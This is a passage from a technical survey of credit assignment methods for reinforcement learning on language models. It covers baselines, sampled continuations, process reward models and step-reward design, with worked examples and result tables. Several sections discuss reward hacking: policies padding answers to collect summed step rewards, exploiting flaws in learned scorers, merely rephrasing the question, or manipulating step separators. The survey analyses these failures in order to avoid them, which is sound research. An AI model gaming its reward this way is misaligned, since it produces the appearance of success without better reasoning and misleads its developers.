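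### Mixing group and critic baselines

A developer can switch baselines during a run. Pan and colleagues compute the critic's explained variance for each group of responses. If it is positive, they subtract the critic's predictions; otherwise, they subtract the group's average reward. A negative explained variance means the critic's predictions add more noise than they remove, which often happens early in training.

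EVPO beat both PPO and GRPO on all four tasks. It scored 60.4% on Sokoban and 41.6% in mathematics, compared with 31.4% and 37.9% for the better of the two. Each figure is the best score during training on just 32 problems, with 16 attempts at each, so the margins are rough. EVPO also uses a group's rewards to choose that group's baseline, so the baseline depends partly on the response it is used to evaluate, which can bias the gradient.

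TETHER, from Venkatraman and colleagues, avoids this problem and blends the baselines instead of switching between them:

$$b_t=(1-\rho)\,b^{\text{group}}+\rho\,\hat V(s_t)$$

Here $b^{\text{group}}$ is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. After each batch, a least-squares fit finds the $\rho$ that would have best predicted the rewards. TETHER averages this value with earlier ones and uses the result only for the next batch, so no response affects its own baseline. Training starts at $\rho=0$, which uses only the group baseline, and $\rho$ rises as the critic becomes more accurate.

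For each correct solution in the group of five algebra solutions, the other four have an average reward of 0.25. If the critic correctly predicts 0.8 after the substitution, the advantage of the next step is 0.75 with the group baseline and 0.2 with the critic. An equal blend of the two ($\rho=0.5$) gives a baseline of 0.525 and an advantage of 0.475. A blend can predict rewards better than either baseline alone when the two make different mistakes.

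Venkatraman and colleagues tested TETHER with an ordinary critic on four tasks, averaging two or three runs of each:

| Task | Compared with the critic alone | Compared with the group mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed reasoning puzzles | Better | Better |
| Predicting program inputs and outputs | Better | About equal |
| Sudoku | Better | Worse |
| Formal proofs in Lean | Better | Better |

Sudoku ended with the highest $\rho$, even though training with the critic alone had gone worst there. By then the critic predicted rewards fairly well, so Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that its poor predictions early in training set the policy back and that the damage compounded. They pretrained their critics for only 20 updates, compared with 250 for Wei and colleagues' agents, and longer pretraining might have prevented some of the damage.

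TETHER still needs a critic, and its runs used two more eight-GPU machines than the group-mean runs. It did better on the puzzles and proofs when both methods sampled the same number of responses, but a developer using the group mean could have used the extra machines to sample more.

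## Estimating the value of a step by sampling continuations

Researchers sample continuations to test a critic, but they can also use them in place of the critic during training. Few reinforcement learning environments allow this, because it requires returning to an intermediate state. Gym, a standard collection of simulated tasks, can restart a task only from its beginning. With text, feeding the prefix back into the model restores the intermediate state.

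For each batch, *VinePPO* works as follows:

1. Sample responses as usual and divide each one into steps.
2. From the prefix before each step, sample $K$ fresh continuations and average their rewards.
3. Subtract the average before each step from the average after it.
4. Give every token in the step this difference as its advantage, and update the policy with PPO's clipped objective.

If $s_t$ is the prefix before step $t$ and $R_k$ is the reward of the $k$-th continuation, then

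$$\hat V(s_t)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k,\qquad \hat A_t=\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$$

For the last step, the response's own reward replaces $\hat V(s_{t+1})$. The policy does not train on the continuations, which serve only to estimate values.

The policy gradient is unbiased for any $K$, even $K=1$. A single continuation succeeds with probability $V(s)$, so its reward of 0 or 1 is correct on average, and more continuations only reduce the noise. The average after the step is therefore an unbiased estimate of $Q$. The average before the step comes from continuations that don't depend on the step, so it is a valid baseline. In effect, this is GAE at λ = 0 with a critic that is noisy but never systematically wrong. (PPO still adds its own bias when it clips updates and reuses a batch.)

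### How noisy the estimates are

If a prefix has a true value of 0.5, the average outcome of nine continuations has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/9}\approx0.17$. The difference between two such independent averages has a standard deviation of about 0.24. In the algebra example, restating the problem has a true advantage of zero, but its estimate would typically be off by 0.23. The substitution's true advantage of 0.4 would usually be noticeable above this noise, but an advantage of 0.05 or 0.1 would not. Reducing the standard deviation of the difference to 0.05 would take 200 continuations from each prefix.

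With too few continuations, the method can be noisier than the one it replaces. When the value is near 0.5, a step's weight has a variance of $0.5/K$, while the return minus an exact value has a variance of 0.25. Sampling therefore improves on an exact critic at λ = 1 only when $K$ is at least 3, although it can improve on an inaccurate critic with a smaller $K$.

Neighboring steps also share the value estimate for the state between them. If the continuations sampled from that state do badly by chance, the earlier step gets too little credit and the later one too much, by the same amount. This may have happened in one of the solutions in *VinePPO*. The model was adding 2 to a fraction, and two steps in a row got advantages of −0.3 and +0.4, though neither was a mistake or an insight.

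Noise is much lower where the outcome is nearly certain. At a true value of 0.98, nine continuations all succeed 83% of the time, so the estimates for two neighboring steps are both exactly 1 about 70% of the time.

### What a 20-step response costs

A 20-step response has 20 prefixes to evaluate, one before each step, so nine continuations from each makes 180. Continuations from later prefixes are shorter. If all steps are equally long and each continuation is as long as the text it replaces, the continuations contain

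$$9\times\frac{20+19+\dots+1}{20}=94.5$$

times as many tokens as the response itself. For $n$ steps, the multiple is $K(n+1)/2$. If steps stay the same length while responses grow, the total cost grows roughly with the square of the response's length.

VinePPO reports generating up to 30,000 tokens per second with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 GPUs. At that speed, evaluating 20 prefixes of a 23,000-token response would take 72 seconds, and a batch of 512 such responses would take more than ten hours.

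### VinePPO's training results

The VinePPO experiments used much shorter responses, at most 1,024 tokens long. The team trained DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B on MATH (competition problems) and GSM8K (grade-school word problems). Every reinforcement learning method started from the same model and sampled 64 responses per problem over the whole run. VinePPO used nine continuations per prefix and kept the settings the team had tuned for PPO.

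VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models on both datasets, with a larger lead on MATH. Its updates took longer, but it needed fewer of them to match PPO's best accuracy on MATH:

| Model | Seconds per update, PPO | Seconds per update, VinePPO | Reduction in updates | Reduction in total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9-fold | 3.0-fold |
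| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8-fold | 1.51-fold |

The figures for the larger model are consistent, since 2.8 times fewer updates, each taking 1.87 times as long, give a speedup of about 1.5 times. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives 1.9 instead of 3.0. VinePPO's early updates may have been faster than its average, but otherwise the threefold speedup looks too high.

PPO used λ = 1 here, so its critic's errors caused no bias, and VinePPO probably did better mostly because its estimates were less noisy. In tests on RhoMath, accuracy rose as $K$ increased from 1 to 3 to 9, which supports this explanation. Larger values of $K$ also made learning faster in total time, even though each update took longer.

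Lower noise helps most when few steps matter, and most estimated advantages were close to zero. In one eight-step solution about the vertex of a parabola, only the two steps that completed the square had nonzero estimates, 0.2 and 0.5. VinePPO leaves steps with zero advantage out of the loss. The team believes this is why VinePPO drifted less from the reference model than PPO did at the same accuracy.

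### Fewer and larger segments

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to evaluate fewer prefixes. *Segment Policy Optimization* (SPO; Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) places segment boundaries according to the model's uncertainty. Its method for short solutions, SPO-chain, ends a segment once it contains five tokens to which the model gave a probability below 0.9, and samples nine continuations at each boundary. Only tokens below this threshold receive the segment's advantage, because an almost certain token can hardly have changed the chance of success.

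On GSM8K with RhoMath 1.1B, SPO-chain was more accurate than VinePPO and spent less time generating text. Ending a segment after every two uncertain tokens worked only slightly better than after every five, while waiting for 100 worked much worse. Guo and colleagues also tested the restriction to uncertain tokens separately:

| Tokens updated | GRPO | SPO-chain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 45.7% | 55.0% |
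| Only those with probability below 0.9 | 53.6% | 56.7% |

The restriction alone raised GRPO's accuracy by 7.9 points without extra sampling. When both methods use it, the segment values add only 3.1 points, so most of the 11-point gap between SPO-chain and ordinary GRPO comes from the restriction rather than from sampling continuations.

The restriction can also bias GRPO's gradient, because the restriction depends on which token the model picked. Suppose a common token has a probability of 0.95, a rare one has 0.05, and the choice between them doesn't matter. At a promising prefix, GRPO gives both tokens a positive average weight, and their updates normally cancel. If GRPO updates only the rare token, training makes that token more likely. This may keep responses varied, which could be part of why the restriction helps.

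### Trees of continuations

VinePPO and SPO-chain discard their continuations after using them to estimate values. For longer responses, Guo and colleagues propose SPO-tree, which also trains on its continuations. The model writes six opening segments for a problem, continues each in six ways, and finishes each of those 36 partial solutions in six ways, producing 216 complete responses.

A segment's value is the average reward of all the responses that pass through it, and its advantage is that value minus the average for its siblings. The siblings' average also estimates the value of their shared prefix, so the advantage is again a change in value. An opening segment's value is an average over 36 outcomes, a middle segment's is an average over six, and a final segment's is a single outcome.

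Sharing segments saves tokens. If every response has 1,800 tokens in three equal segments, the tree takes 154,800 tokens, compared with 388,800 for 216 separate responses. The saving shrinks as the final segment gets longer, because responses don't share that segment.

Guo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on MATH, first with a limit of about 2,000 tokens and then 4,000. They tested it on 500 held-out problems with different limits:

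| Token limit in testing | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

SPO-tree's lead over GRPO falls from 11.6 points to 0.8 when the model has enough tokens to finish its answers. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from reaching answers in fewer tokens, not from solving more problems.

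### Values from ordinary groups

Sullivan and Koller's analysis of GRPO showed that shared prefixes in an ordinary group already provide rough value estimates. Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, use these estimates explicitly, without sampling anything extra. Their method, TEMPO, adds the change in estimated value to GRPO's advantage:

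$$\hat A_{i,t}=\frac{(R_i-\bar R)+\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)}{\sigma_R}$$

The added term is nonzero only where responses diverge. In the group of five algebra solutions, the estimated value rises from 0.4 to 0.67 at the first token of the sentence that three of them share. TEMPO therefore adds 0.27 to the advantage at that token in each of the three solutions before dividing by $\sigma_R$.

Those additions total 0.8, the same as GRPO's own weights on that token, so TEMPO doubles the update there. At any shared prefix, the added terms produce the update GRPO would make using only the responses that pass through that prefix. TEMPO therefore gives more weight to shared prefixes and uses a more local baseline for them.

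The training runs used six responses per prompt and a limit of 1,024 tokens. Qwen3-4B scored 91.0% on MATH with TEMPO and 87.6% with GRPO. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it scored 79.2% with TEMPO and 76.1% with GRPO. TEMPO reached GRPO's best accuracy 1.4 times faster on MATH and 1.6 times faster on MedQA.

The size of the gain is uncertain. With Qwen3-1.7B on MATH, the lead is 4.6 points in the main comparison but only about 0.5 to 2 points in a separate experiment with groups of three to nine responses. Tran and colleagues found that the added term largely vanishes when responses share few prefixes.

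Other methods create branches deliberately. *BRIAR* (2026) lists several, including TreeRL, which branches at high-entropy tokens. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) samples four responses per prompt and forks each once into two new continuations, for 12 scored responses in total. The software reuses its stored computations for each prefix, so it generates only the new text. *TreeAdv* (2026) also branches where the model is uncertain, and reports higher accuracy with shorter responses for the same number of samples, mostly in mathematics.

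### Responses of 10,000 tokens or more

VinePPO and TEMPO trained on responses of up to 1,024 tokens, and SPO on up to about 4,000. Guo and colleagues left VinePPO out of their long-response experiments because it required too much computation, and say that limited computing resources kept them from testing SPO on longer responses.

Larger steps reduce the computation needed for long responses. *GPO* (2025) split solutions of about 190 lines into steps of 15 lines, which left about 13 prefixes to evaluate. It still improved on its baselines in an experiment with 1,000 training questions and 200 test questions.

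One can also evaluate a single prefix per response. In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) did this with reasoning models that used more than 20,000 tokens per AIME problem on average. They cut each response 90% of the way through its reasoning, sampled eight continuations, and replaced the original reward with the continuations' average reward. GRPO then gave the whole response one advantage. Each continuation is short, so this only about doubles the compute used for sampling.

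The average mainly corrects for luck at the end of a response. When a short response to a hard problem was correct, continuations sampled from 90% of the way through it succeeded only 74% of the time, so many of these correct answers were partly guesses. When a wrong response gets a positive advantage, the method replaces it with a correct continuation sampled from it before training.

For tokens before the cut, averaging removes noise without adding bias. Tokens after the cut can't affect the new reward, so unless the method has replaced the ending, their weights are noise and produce no update on average. This helps explain why cutting within the first quarter of the reasoning made the model worse than before training. Cutting 50% or 75% of the way through worked nearly as well as cutting at 90%.

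A 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model scored 95.4% on AIME 2026 with this method and 91.5% with GRPO. Sampling eight times as many ordinary responses raised GRPO's score only to 91.9%. With a Qwen model of similar size, the method's lead over GRPO was one percentage point. These margins are imprecise because Qian and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint by its AIME scores, and four percentage points is about one of the 30 problems.

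This is good evidence that sampled continuations can help at more than 20,000 tokens, but the method doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones within the reasoning. None of the experiments with VinePPO, SPO or TEMPO shows that measuring many steps per response is practical at 10,000 tokens or more.

In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) also return to a single point, the first wrong step in a failed response. They ask the model to identify that step, sample a group of new continuations from just before it, and train only on the new text. On LiveCodeBench, the model learned two to three times as fast with this method as with either GRPO or returning to a random step. The choice of step therefore matters, and the method depends on how well the model can find its own mistakes.

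### Why re-feeding a prefix doesn't restore it exactly

All these methods assume that continuing from a prefix restores the state the model was in when it first wrote that prefix. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) shows that this is only approximately true. A model stores intermediate results for every token as it writes, and re-feeding the text computes them again. The order in which a GPU adds numbers can depend on what else is in the batch and on whether it processes the tokens together or one at a time. A different order slightly changes the rounding errors, and therefore the probabilities for the next token.

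Matteson tested the effect on GSM8K at tokens where the model had nearly chosen a different token. For each one, he sampled continuations after the original token and after the runner-up, and took the difference in success rate as the original token's credit. He did this three times with the same random seeds, twice from the stored results and once from re-fed text.

In the main test, with four continuations after each token, re-feeding changed whether the credit was positive, zero or negative in 33.8% of cases, compared with 15.1% for repeating the measurement from the stored results. Across six test configurations, the gap between the two rates was 14 to 28 percentage points. Most changes were to or from zero. In the main test, re-feeding reversed a positive or negative credit in only 3.9% of cases.

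The changes showed no clear tendency to raise or lower credit, so they should do little harm to training that averages over many tokens. The fixed seeds also make the effect look larger than it would be in VinePPO. A tiny change in probability can flip one sampled token and change the rest of the continuation. But VinePPO samples its continuations at random anyway, so re-feeding mostly gives it a different random sample from nearly the same distribution.

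The noise matters more when a researcher uses the estimates to pick out individual "critical" tokens. Matteson selected tokens whose estimated credit was at least 0.5 in absolute value. The sets chosen from stored results and from re-fed text shared 68% of their combined tokens, compared with 84% for two sets chosen from stored results. Zhang therefore recommends repeating measurements that should agree and reporting how much they differ. Software that always adds numbers in the same order removes the problem but runs somewhat slower. When Matteson used it, all three measurements agreed exactly.

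## Rewarding individual reasoning steps

Sampling continuations measures the value of each step directly, but the developer must generate new samples at every update. A process reward model takes less compute to use because the developer trains it in advance to score individual steps, and it can then score every step of a solution in one pass.

### What a step score can mean

A step score can measure whether the step is correct, how likely success is after it, or how much the step changed that likelihood. The second is a value and the third is an advantage. In the four-step algebra problem, they come apart:

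| Step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Change in that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the problem | Yes | 0.4 | 0 |
| Choosing the neat substitution | Yes | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| Choosing the clumsy approach | Yes | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Tidying the equation after the substitution | Yes | 0.8 | 0 |
| Getting the final calculation wrong | No | 0 | −0.8 |

The first four steps are all correct, but only the substitution helps. Tidying the equation has a high value only because the substitution came before it. A wrong step can also have a high value if the model usually corrects its mistakes.

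Zhang warns against merging such quantities into a single notion of "credit" and treats a process reward model's scores as proxies until someone checks them against sampled continuations or a similar test.

### From human labels to automatic ones

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared two reward models on grade-school problems. One learned to predict after each step whether the final answer would be correct, so its score was an estimate of the partial solution's value. The other learned from 9,856 human labels to predict whether all the steps so far were correct.

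The team then used each reward model to select solutions or steps for the policy to imitate. Final-answer error was 12.7% with the value-like scores and 12.9% with the correctness scores. Among solutions with correct answers, 3.4% and 3.8%, respectively, contained a reasoning mistake. The two kinds of score gave similar results here, probably because a wrong step in a short word problem usually leads to a wrong answer. The model trained to predict outcomes agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with the outcomes themselves (77%).

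The paper also reports that a policy trained only on final answers made reasoning mistakes in 12.4% of its correct solutions. That policy had seen just five worked examples, whereas the policy with 3.8% had first imitated about 7,000 human-written solutions. Another policy imitated those solutions and then trained only on final answers, and it made mistakes in 3.7% of its correct solutions. The human solutions may therefore explain more of the gap than the step labels do. The estimates are also rough, since the 12.4% would be 2.1% if both raters had to find a mistake and 22.8% if one was enough.

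In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected far more labels, 800,000 across 75,000 solutions to competition problems. Labelers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They stopped at the first negative step. The team counted neutral steps as positive when scoring solutions, so its scores measured correctness rather than progress.

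This reward model, trained on step labels, chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time when selecting from 1,860 solutions to each problem. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes. Neither model was used to train a policy, so these results show that step labels help to select solutions but don't show whether they make good rewards.

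A step can be correct without bringing the solution much closer to an answer. In an early phase of the labeling, labelers judged several candidate steps at a time, and the solution continued from one they had accepted. Lightman and colleagues report that solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made little progress.

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) generated step labels automatically in *Math-Shepherd*. A model sampled eight continuations after each step, and the step counted as good if at least one reached the correct answer. On 160 steps labeled by hand, this rule was right 86% of the time with four continuations, but it was less accurate with more.

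This is expected, because the rule tests whether success is *possible*. If the model recovers from a certain mistake 10% of the time, the rule labels the mistake as good 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% of the time with eight. The rule errs in the other direction on hard problems. If continuations from a correct step succeed only 5% of the time, all eight fail about two-thirds of the time, and the rule labels the step as bad.

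The *Math-Shepherd* team used the resulting reward model in PPO, with a reward after every step. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Policy and test | Before PPO | PPO with outcome scores | PPO with step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

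Step scores worked better than outcome scores every time, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. But the outcome scores also came from a learned model, so the comparison doesn't show that step scores work better than a verifier.

The reward model also became less useful as the policy improved. Before PPO, using it to choose among 256 Mistral solutions to each MATH problem was 2.2 percentage points more accurate than taking a majority vote. After PPO, it was 1.2 points less accurate. *Math-Shepherd* suggests that the original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger policy.

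### Why adding up step scores rewards padding

Reinforcement learning normally maximizes the sum of rewards, so it matters what a step's score means. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the reward from a process reward model as a discounted sum of success probabilities, one for each step. Without discounting, a solution with four steps that each have a success probability of 0.8 gets a reward of 3.2, while one with eight such steps gets 6.4 even though it is no more likely to be right.

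When step scores are added up, a long wrong solution can earn more than a short correct one. A correct four-step solution with scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 1 earns 3.4, while a wrong eight-step solution with seven scores of 0.8 and a final 0 earns 5.6. Correctness scores have the same flaw, because every true but useless sentence earns another point.

Subtracting 1 from every score would reverse the problem. Four steps would then earn a total reward of −0.8 and eight would earn −1.6, so training would favor stopping early even when more steps would help.

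Rewarding each step with the change in value avoids both problems because the changes telescope to the outcome minus the starting value, as the TD errors in GAE do at λ = 1. The successful algebra solution earns 0.6 in total, and four added filler sentences would each earn zero. This is the safe form of reward shaping that Ng and colleagues described in 1999.

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) used both kinds of sum. In their first experiment, GPT-2 learned to write less toxic text, and the reward for each sentence was the drop in a toxicity classifier's score. These rewards added up to the starting score minus the final score. The comparison run used a single reward of 1 minus the final score, so the two totals differed only by a constant.

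Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.081 with a reward after each sentence and to 0.130 with a single reward at the end. Both runs had the same goal, so the difference came from the timing of the rewards. However, the outputs had at most 48 tokens, and a classifier can score the toxicity of an unfinished text much more easily than a reward model can score an unfinished proof.

In the second experiment, people marked errors in answers to factual questions, and the team trained separate reward models for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. Each sentence added 0.5 to the reward if it passed the factual check and subtracted 0.5 if it failed. Each clause added 0.3 if it was relevant and subtracted 0.3 if it wasn't. After training, 82.5% of sentences passed the factual check, so an extra sentence added about 0.33 on average, while an extra clause added about 0.01 for relevance.

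That factual reward and a reward for completeness both favor longer answers. Without the relevance reward, answers became 76% longer and the model copied large amounts of text from its source passages. People preferred answers from the model trained with all three rewards to those from ordinary preference training in 30.5% of cases, and had the opposite preference in 24.5%. Balancing the rewards against one another took some tuning of their weights.

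A policy can also exploit the way a developer divides text into steps, because the policy writes the separators. *ExpRL* (2026) marked the start of each step with three hash signs. After training with step rewards, many responses contained only one step or none. A run without a clipped-length penalty kept a broad range of step counts, so *ExpRL* attributes the drop in steps mainly to that penalty. But the two runs started from different versions of Qwen3-4B, which makes the cause less certain.

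The number of tokens in a step can matter too. If every token received the step's whole reward, a 50-token step would receive ten times as much in total as a five-token step with the same reward. *PAMT* (2026), a machine translation method, instead divides the reward evenly among the step's tokens. The reward for each step is how much it increases the predictability of the reference translation, so these rewards also telescope.

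### Measuring progress under another policy

Rewarding each step by the change in value doesn't reward padding. But if those changes are calculated exactly under the current policy, they sum to the outcome minus a constant, so adding them to the outcome reward only changes its scale. VinePPO benefited from measuring the current policy's step advantages because the measurements were less noisy, not because they changed the direction of training.

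Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore measure progress under a different policy, which they call the prover. They sample the prover's continuations from many prefixes and train a process advantage verifier (PAV) to predict how much each step changes the prover's chance of success. The policy $\pi$ then learns with this weight on each step:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha\,A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

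Here $Q^\pi$ is the policy's chance of success after the step, $A^\mu$ is how much the step changes the prover $\mu$'s chance of success, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Each step gets only its own bonus. If it also got the bonuses of all later steps, the sum would telescope to the outcome minus a baseline, and the prover would again make no difference on average.

The bonus can help when the policy almost never solves a problem. Outcome rewards then provide little information, but a step that helps the prover gets a positive bonus even in a failed solution. However, training no longer maximizes only the policy's own success, so it may reinforce a technique that the prover can complete but the policy can't.

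A prover can't separate good steps from bad ones if it is so weak that it fails whatever the policy writes, or so strong that it always succeeds. Setlur and colleagues recommend starting with a prover that samples $K$ attempts from a policy like the current one and keeps the best. If one attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the best of $K$ succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. The table shows how this changes the gap between two possible steps when $K=4$.

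| Chance of success after the worse and better step | Gap for one attempt | Gap for the best of four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 and 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.0001 |

The prover magnifies differences between steps on hard problems and nearly erases them on easy ones. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much one update improves the policy. The bound rises when the prover's advantages vary more between steps and falls when they conflict with the policy's own advantages.

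When the reward for a step was the prover's chance of success, instead of the change in that chance, the trained policies only rephrased the question. A strong prover can succeed after almost any opening, so restating the question gets nearly the full reward.

With PAV rewards, Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters scored over 7 points higher on MATH than with outcome rewards alone, and reached the same accuracy in about a sixth of the training iterations. This reduction in iterations doesn't account for the continuations needed to train the verifier. Setlur and colleagues report that earlier step rewards based on automatic labels had gained only 1 to 2 points over outcome rewards.

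The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both policies, even though both soon became stronger than it. The trained policies also solved more of the problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Part of the gain therefore seems to come from exploration, beyond any reduction in noise.

### Scoring a response by its worst step

*Stop Summation* (2025) introduces a method called PURE, which keeps ordinary step scores but replaces their sum with their minimum:

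$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\min(r_1,\dots,r_n)\right]$$

Four steps that each score 0.8 earn a total reward of 0.8, and so do eight such steps. An extra step can only lower the total or leave it unchanged.

The idea comes from earlier methods for choosing among solutions, which combined step scores in similar ways. *Math-Shepherd* ranked solutions by their lowest step score. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, which selected a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 77.6% for the minimum. However, multiplying penalizes longer solutions. If every step scores 0.98, a 20-step solution gets 0.67 and a 40-step solution gets 0.45.

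To turn the minimum score into step rewards, one can assign it to the worst step and give every other step a reward of zero. Every step up to and including the worst one then has that score as its return, and later steps have a return of zero. This is sensible if the score measures correctness, because later steps couldn't have prevented the mistake.

Taking the minimum makes less sense with value scores. The successful algebra solution has values of 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 and 1 after its four steps. The minimum is 0.4, at the harmless first step, and the substitution that solved the problem has a return of zero. Taking the minimum also favors fewer or vaguer steps, because each new step could get a low score.

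In the PURE experiments, summing step scores made training collapse almost at once, while taking the minimum matched the accuracy of verifier rewards in about 30% as many training steps. The best model, based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, still needed a verifier for a tenth of the training problems and averaged 53.3% on five sets of mathematics problems. Taking the minimum therefore reduces the harm from padding, but a policy can still exploit a scorer that gives high scores to bad steps.

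### Learning step rewards from outcomes

PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, needs no step labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes it as deriving an implicit process reward from outcome labels and updating the reward model on the policy's own responses. The reward model is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$, and the reward for a token is

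$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model. The sum of these rewards over a response is its total score. Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that the total, converted from log odds to a probability, predicts whether the response is correct.

This resembles the TPPO critic, which also adds up one number per token to get the log odds of success. TPPO trains its predictions at every prefix, whereas PRIME trains only the total for the complete response. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1 under both of PRIME's models, so if some tokens have a positive reward, others must have a negative one. PRIME therefore cannot give every possible token a bonus for making the response longer, although particular filler phrases could still get positive rewards.

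Cui and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and compared PRIME with RLOO using only outcome rewards. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps and finished with a reward 6.9% higher. Their headline figure, an average gain of 15.1 points on reasoning tests, is measured against the model before reinforcement learning, so it includes the gain that outcome rewards alone would have produced.

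A scorer can also learn to write out its checks. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes TIPS, in which a model reasons about a solution, labels each step and then predicts whether the final answer is correct. Its reward depends only on that last prediction. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 3,200 solutions performed strongly on ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in solutions.

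The method assumes that checking steps carefully makes the final prediction more accurate. If a model can judge the answer without checking the steps, the reward does little to train it to label them correctly. The step labels have their own credit assignment problem because a single reward covers all of them.

### DeepSeek's objections and the replies

Most of these methods respond to problems that DeepSeek also met. *DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, the model being trained tends to exploit a learned scorer, and retraining the scorer takes more computation and complicates the system. The DeepSeek team found process reward models useful for ranking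 solutions and guiding search, but judged their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the added computation and complexity.

PRIME answers the first objection by scoring tokens, which need no step boundaries. It partly answers the second by using only outcome labels, although nothing in its training checks that the reward falls on the right tokens. Process advantage verifiers answer the second objection by measuring whether a step raises a prover's success rate, which doesn't require deciding whether the step is correct.

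The third objection has proved harder to answer. *VeriGate* (2026) still warns that policies trained directly on process reward scores can exploit flaws in the scorer without reasoning any better. Telescoping prevents padding only if the scores are changes in one consistent value, and it can't correct errors in that value. PRIME keeps its reward model current by retraining it on new responses, which is the additional work that DeepSeek wanted to avoid.

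### Whether step feedback is statistically necessary

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from only the total reward of each response requires at most a polynomial factor more data, in the number of steps, than learning from the reward of each step. The result depends on standard coverage assumptions, which require the data to include the prefixes and actions of a good policy often enough. A learner can then work out each step's contribution by comparing many responses that overlap in different ways.

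The theorem depends heavily on its assumption. Suppose a solution requires ten correct choices, each between two options, and the model guesses. Only one response in 1,024 succeeds on average, so a learner with outcome feedback will typically need about a thousand responses to see a single success. With feedback on each choice, it could learn them one after another from a few dozen responses. This is consistent with the theorem, because the guessing model's data cover the correct path poorly and the bound on the data needed grows as coverage gets worse.

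A polynomial factor can also be large in practice. Even a factor equal to the number of steps would mean 100 times as much data for a 100-step solution. The theorem concerns the amount of data, not the computation needed to learn from it.

The theorem also assumes that the step rewards add up to the outcome. Human labels can contain information that the outcome lacks, such as whether a correct answer rests on a mistake. The theorem doesn't show that outcomes can replace such labels. These labels matter most if the developer wants sound reasoning as well as correct answers.

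Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as a process reward. With any prover, the changes in value telescope when summed across steps, so the best policy stays the same. This guarantee does not cover Setlur and colleagues' bonus, because the bonus credits each step with only its own change in value.

### Step rewards in 2026

Researchers continue to report gains, mostly with small models. In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) add scores from an existing process reward model to GRPO's advantage. Each token gets the score of its own step, plus a share of an extra reward or penalty based on the token's influence on that score. Scores from later steps aren't added to earlier tokens, so those tokens don't get more weight when the solution is longer.

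The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | GRPO with step scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 | 48.0 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.8 | 26.4 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.8 | 50.4 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking mode | 63.3 | 66.7 | 69.2 |

For each model, the runs differed only in the reward. But the scorer was trained separately, so its scores carry information that GRPO's 0/1 check doesn't provide. Part of the gain may therefore come from the policy learning what the scorer had already learned, and a stronger policy would have less to learn from the same scorer. The model that was already the most accurate gained the least, 2.5 points.

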